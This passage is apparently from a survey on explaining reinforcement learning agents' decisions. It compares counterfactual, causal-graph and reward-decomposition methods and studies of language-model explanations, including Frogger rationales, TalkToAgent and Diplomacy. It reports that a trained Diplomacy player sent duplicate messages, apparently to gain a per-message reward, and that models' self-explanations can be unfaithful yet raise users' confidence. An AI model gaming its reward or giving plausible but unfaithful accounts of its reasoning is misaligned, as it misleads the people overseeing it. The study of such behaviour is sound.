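The impossible states came from the network that rewrites states directly. Such a network can, for example, put more bikes at a station than the station can hold. The search methods avoid this because they only visit states the simulator can produce, but they take half a minute or more, which is a long wait for someone who has asked a question.

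All four methods change too many features to give a short answer. Each state has 38 features, and even RACCER-HTS returns a state that differs from the original in about 12 of them. A person who sees 12 changes can't tell which ones mattered to the agent. The distal model's answer about barracks, which changed only one number, was much easier to understand.

However, the distal model tests its change only on a surrogate tree, while RACCER-HTS checks that the agent itself would act differently in the new state, so RACCER's answers are better evidence about the policy. A developer could combine both strengths by changing the new state's features back one at a time, as long as the agent still chooses the foil. The remaining differences would make a shorter explanation, although some intermediate states might be impossible in the game.

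Searching forward can also answer "why not?" with "not yet", an answer that the other methods miss and that is often correct in a building game. In the depot example, RACCER-Advance might find a state a few steps later in which the agent has another depot and more soldiers and builds barracks.

The experiment accepted any different action rather than requiring a particular foil, so sending nine bikes instead of ten would apparently count. It also involved no users. Gajcin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which counterfactual explanations improved people's understanding of an agent, but they leave a user study of their own system to future work.

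### What each method needs

The table includes the hand-built and learned causal graphs for comparison. A "simulator" is any model that can predict the next state, including a learned one.

| Method | From a person | From the agent | Simulator | Answers "why not?" | Uses the policy itself | Gives text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | causal graph, goals, templates | records of training | no, only the graph's fitted equations | yes, for single actions | no | yes |
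| Distal explanation model | causal graph, goals, templates | records of training | no | yes, for single actions | no, a surrogate tree | yes |
| Learned graph (Yu and colleagues) | variables, reward parts, thresholds | records of play and the policy | learned with the graph | yes, though the worked examples cover only "why?" | yes, to choose later actions | causal chains, which a person can put into words |
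| Learned graph (*CausalXRL*) | named features | records of play | no | not directly | no, a surrogate | no, a graph |
| Relevant-variable templates | full model with readable names | the best policy under that model | yes, with exact probabilities | yes | yes, if the agent is a planner that uses the model | yes |
| Expected consequences | concepts, outcomes, templates | value estimates | yes | yes, including whole courses of action | yes | yes |
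| Reward decomposition | named reward parts | a separate estimate for each part | no | yes | yes, its value estimates | bar chart, which a template could put into words |
| Videos of both futures | choice of scenes and display | the policy and its value estimates | yes, one that can return to an earlier state | yes, for the second-best action | yes | no |
| Counterfactual states | readable features | the policy, or records of its choices | yes for RACCER, no for GANterfactual-RL | yes, by showing when the agent would act differently | yes for RACCER | no |

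Only a few of these methods have been compared with each other in the experiments with people described so far. Madumal and colleagues compared the action influence model with simplified relevant-variable sentences and later with the distal model. Amitai and colleagues compared reward decomposition with videos of both futures. Reward decomposition has also been compared with saliency maps and policy summaries, which are not in the table because they don't compare an action with a foil. The four ways of finding counterfactual states have been compared only on computed measures such as speed.

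None of these experiments compared a causal graph with reward decomposition. Amitai and colleagues left out causal explanations because such explanations need extra information, such as a graph. We can't tell which is better by comparing scores from separate experiments, because participants mostly predicted the agent's next action in the StarCraft II experiments but judged what the agent valued in the driving experiments.

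## Can a language model write the answers?

A language model can answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?" in fluent sentences without a causal graph or a template, but it is hard to make sure the explanation matches what drives the agent's policy.

### Learning to sound like a player

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to explain moves in the arcade game Frogger as if a person had made them. In the game, a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping between logs. They argued that people often don't know how they reached a decision and make up a plausible reason when pressed, but that listeners still accept such reasons as some insight into the speaker's mind.

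Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which produced 225 moves paired with reasons. The researchers used these to write a grammar that generates suitable sentences for each situation, and trained the network on the grammar's output. In situations outside its training data, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always using the most common rule.

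This score measures whether a sentence fits the situation, not whether it gives the agent's reason. The network's only inputs are the board before the move, the move, and the board afterwards. If two agents made the same move in the same position for different reasons, the network would give the same explanation for both.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) replaced the grammar with more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. One version of the network received a window of 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. In a study with 128 people, both versions' explanations got higher ratings than randomly chosen reasons but lower ratings than the best human ones. When another 65 people compared the two versions, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board explanations, and 15 chose the other version.

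The researchers had chosen the small window because a reinforcement learning agent could play well with only that view. The whole-board explanations could therefore mention cars and logs that such an agent never saw. One participant praised them for taking into account "the entire picture", which the program that wrote them did but the agent would not. The study didn't test whether the explanations matched an agent's policy, because the moves they explained came from human players. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decisions for speed.

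More recent systems use language models to put evidence from other tools into words, to infer reasons from a record of play, or to explain the model's own moves.

### Putting computed evidence into words

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that answers free-form questions about a trained agent. They tested it on a standard control problem rather than a game. The agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the water in two lower tanks at target levels, while water also drains into them from two upper tanks. One of their sample questions asks why the agent doesn't set pump 1 to 2.5 and pump 2 to 7.5 between seconds 4,000 and 4,200. The system answers in four steps:

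1. A language model called the coordinator matches the question to one of five tools and fills in the voltages and times.
2. An ordinary program simulates two futures. In one, the agent controls the pumps throughout. In the other, the voltages stay at 2.5 and 7.5 for 200 seconds before the agent takes over again.
3. The program plots the water levels and rewards in both futures.
4. A second language model, the explainer, receives the plots and a description of the tanks, and writes a short answer.

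The answer was that the fixed voltages would push tank 1 above its target and tank 2 below, for a much lower reward.

Two of the other tools score how much each input affected the action and split the expected reward into parts. The remaining two handle foils that are not specific actions. If the user asks for "more conservative" control, the coordinator turns the phrase into a number α between 0 and 1, and the program calculates

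new voltage = last new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − last new voltage).

With α = 0.3, if the agent jumps from 4 to 8 and stays there, the conservative version goes to 5.2 and then to 6.04. This works for voltages but not for discrete actions such as "build barracks". The last tool could handle those because it has a language model write a new policy as code. A second model checks whether the policy does what the user asked, and a third suggests repairs if it fails.

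#### How often does it go wrong?

With the language model GPT-4.1, the coordinator chose the right tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions when its prompt included examples and 96.6 per cent when it didn't. The smallest model tested scored 88.7 per cent with examples and 85.0 per cent without. GPT-4.1 also filled in the settings correctly every time. Kim and colleagues produced the questions themselves, with a fixed number for each tool, so real users' questions would probably be harder to classify.

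In tests of the code-writing tool on ten requests, run seven times each, the repair step reduced the number of failures. Some of the code ran without errors but did the wrong thing, such as failing to run pump 1 at full power whenever tank 1 was low. The checking model caught these cases, but any it missed would have counted as successes.

The paper gives no error rate for the final text, and one of its sample answers looks wrong. The level in tank 1 first moved in the wrong direction, and the user asked why the agent didn't take the opposite action to prevent this. According to the answer, the opposite action would make this problem worse and destabilise both tanks. But in the main text, the researchers write that the opposite action immediately reduced the problem in tank 1 and made it worse in tank 2. In both accounts the agent's own choice was better overall, but they differ on tank 1,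 which the user asked about.

Confident prose can also hide a mistake in one of the tools. The team found an error in the program that scores the inputs, and fixing it slightly changed a published result and its explanation. The main conclusion held, but readers could not have detected the error from the wording of the first version.

In this design, a simulator and a written description of the system replace the causal graph. The explainer's prompt includes an instruction to relate the simulation results to the description. When an answer gives "strong hydraulic coupling" between the tanks as the cause, the simulation supports the claim that the levels went off target, but the cause comes from the description. A person therefore still supplies causal knowledge by writing the description.

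Anyone can check the numbers by rerunning the simulation. However, comparing two futures explains why the action was a good idea, not why the policy chose it. The input scores come closer to explaining the choice, and a developer could test them by changing the highest-scoring input and rerunning the agent.

### Inferring reasons from a record of play

A language model can also work out the reasons for an agent's actions from the log of a match, without any other tools. Love and colleagues object that such text is not guaranteed to match the controller's reasoning. They were writing about robots that follow behaviour trees, where the explanation can be checked against the known rules.

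They tested two language models on the simulated memory exercise they had used for their own causal program. Each model received the robot's full decision rules, a description of how the state variables affect each other, the log, and examples of correct answers. Like the causal program, each model had to explain the first difference in behaviour caused by changing one attribute of the user, such as attention.

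| Model | Reasons requested | Named the changed attribute | Usable answers | Answers with a variable that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | one | 6% | 190 | 188 |
| phi4 | several | 20% | 195 | 161 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | one | 45% | 195 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | several | 53% | 179 | 31 |

The causal program never missed the changed attribute, but it could list many explanations. A language model limited to one reason could name a real cause and still miss that attribute. If any real cause counts as correct, 59 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's single reasons were right. Both language models were also small enough to run on one desktop computer, and larger ones would probably do better. Love and colleagues add that splitting the work among several specialised models might help.

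Still, the prompts for these models included the controller's actual rules. A neural network has no written rules to include, so a language model would have to rely on the log and its general knowledge of the game. It could then easily describe what a sensible player would be thinking and miss this agent's odd habits.

#### Plausible patterns in Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They used one language model to summarise the logs of hundreds of games, and another to generate 14 hypotheses from the summaries about how the player's behaviour had changed during training. The hypotheses cover long-term trends, so they can't explain why the player attacked Germany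 on a particular turn.

Three experts rated the hypotheses 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness on average. The researchers then tested whether each hypothesis helped other language models tell which of two short excerpts came from earlier in training. Only 3 of the 14 helped significantly, and even that count may be too high, because none of the six examples printed in the paper is significant.

In a further test with 32 people, only the language model's hypothesis that the player increasingly turned against Germany improved accuracy. The test was poorly suited to broad hypotheses, since nobody can recognise a long-planned betrayal in an excerpt of about 200 words. There were also only about 15 answers per hypothesis. Even so, the experts' ratings differed enough from the results that ratings alone are poor evidence for an explanation of this kind.

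A different method did better on the automated test. It tags passages of the log using patterns in another language model's internal activity, then groups related tags into hypotheses, and 26 of the 29 hypotheses passed. The researchers also gave ten of the hypotheses as advice to an untrained player, whose average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report p = 0.006, which is consistent with 20 games in each condition, but the paper describes ten. With ten, p would be about 0.06. Even if the advice helps, it may not explain why the trained player made its moves.

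The player often sent the same message twice, and the same tags led the researchers to a possible reason. The training reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during movement phases. A reader of the log might never guess this, because someone who knows Diplomacy would look for a diplomatic motive. The player had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues confirmed both habits with a keyword search. To test the suspected cause, they could train another player without the message reward and see whether the duplicates disappeared.

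### Asking the player for its own reasons

When the player is a language model, one can ask it why it made a move, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Its words then replace the causal graph. They may describe the decision accurately, but training can give a player a habit, such as sending messages twice, without enabling it to report where the habit came from.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations are useful even if they are not faithful. Their experiment used yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, not games. Participants saw a question and the answer from the language model GPT-4, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

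| 28 participants | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy is only 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Confidence rose much more. Practice may explain some of that rise, since the explanations came in the second phase, but people became far more confident than their accuracy justified.

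Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the second question. For example, one explanation included the fact that eligible American students get free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but misleading. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

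Replacing the participants with language models would have made the explanations look much more helpful. On average, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. These averages include explanations from two models besides GPT-4, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so it is a poor substitute for human participants.

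The language models also did slightly better with explanations written after the answer than with reasoning written before it. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so even if an explanation helps someone predict a model, that isn't evidence that it describes how the model decided.

Researchers can test a stated reason directly in a game. Suppose a language model playing StarCraft II builds a supply depot, and its stated reason is that its army is close to the size limit. A researcher could raise the limit, leave the rest of the state unchanged and prompt the model for a move again, several times if its choices vary. If the model still builds the depot just as often, the stated reason is wrong or incomplete.

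If the model writes its reasoning before the move, the researcher could also edit that reasoning to see whether the move changes. Hong and Roth cite earlier work in which changing a model's explanation did not change its answer.

### Templates or generated text?

In a 2024 user study of robot failures, people rated explanations from a language model as less understandable and less trustworthy than ones from a template, according to Love and colleagues. The study, *Templated vs. Generative* by LeMasurier and colleagues, followed up a system that gave the model the robot's behaviour tree, its current state and any assumptions that had failed. The evidence is limited to ratings and comes from robots rather than games.

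In the early Frogger study, Ehsan and colleagues report that people found the generated reasons more satisfying than two alternatives, a robot that only announced its move and another that recited numbers. Neither alternative gave a reason in words, as a good template would, so the study did not test whether people prefer generated reasons to good templates.

A language model can introduce a cause that is missing from the evidence. Templates avoid this problem, though their wording can be awkward. Love and colleagues therefore suggest using language models only for translation. A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, a causal program finds the reasons, and a language model puts them into plain words. The language model could also shorten the list when the program returns dozens of explanations.

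The action influence model could use the same division of labour, with a language model putting back the numbers that its template leaves out.

A simple program could then check that every variable and number in the sentence also appears in the evidence. This would have caught many of phi4's invented variables, such as "CompletionStatus", but not TalkToAgent's doubtful answer about tank 1, which named a real tank and apparently reversed the effect.
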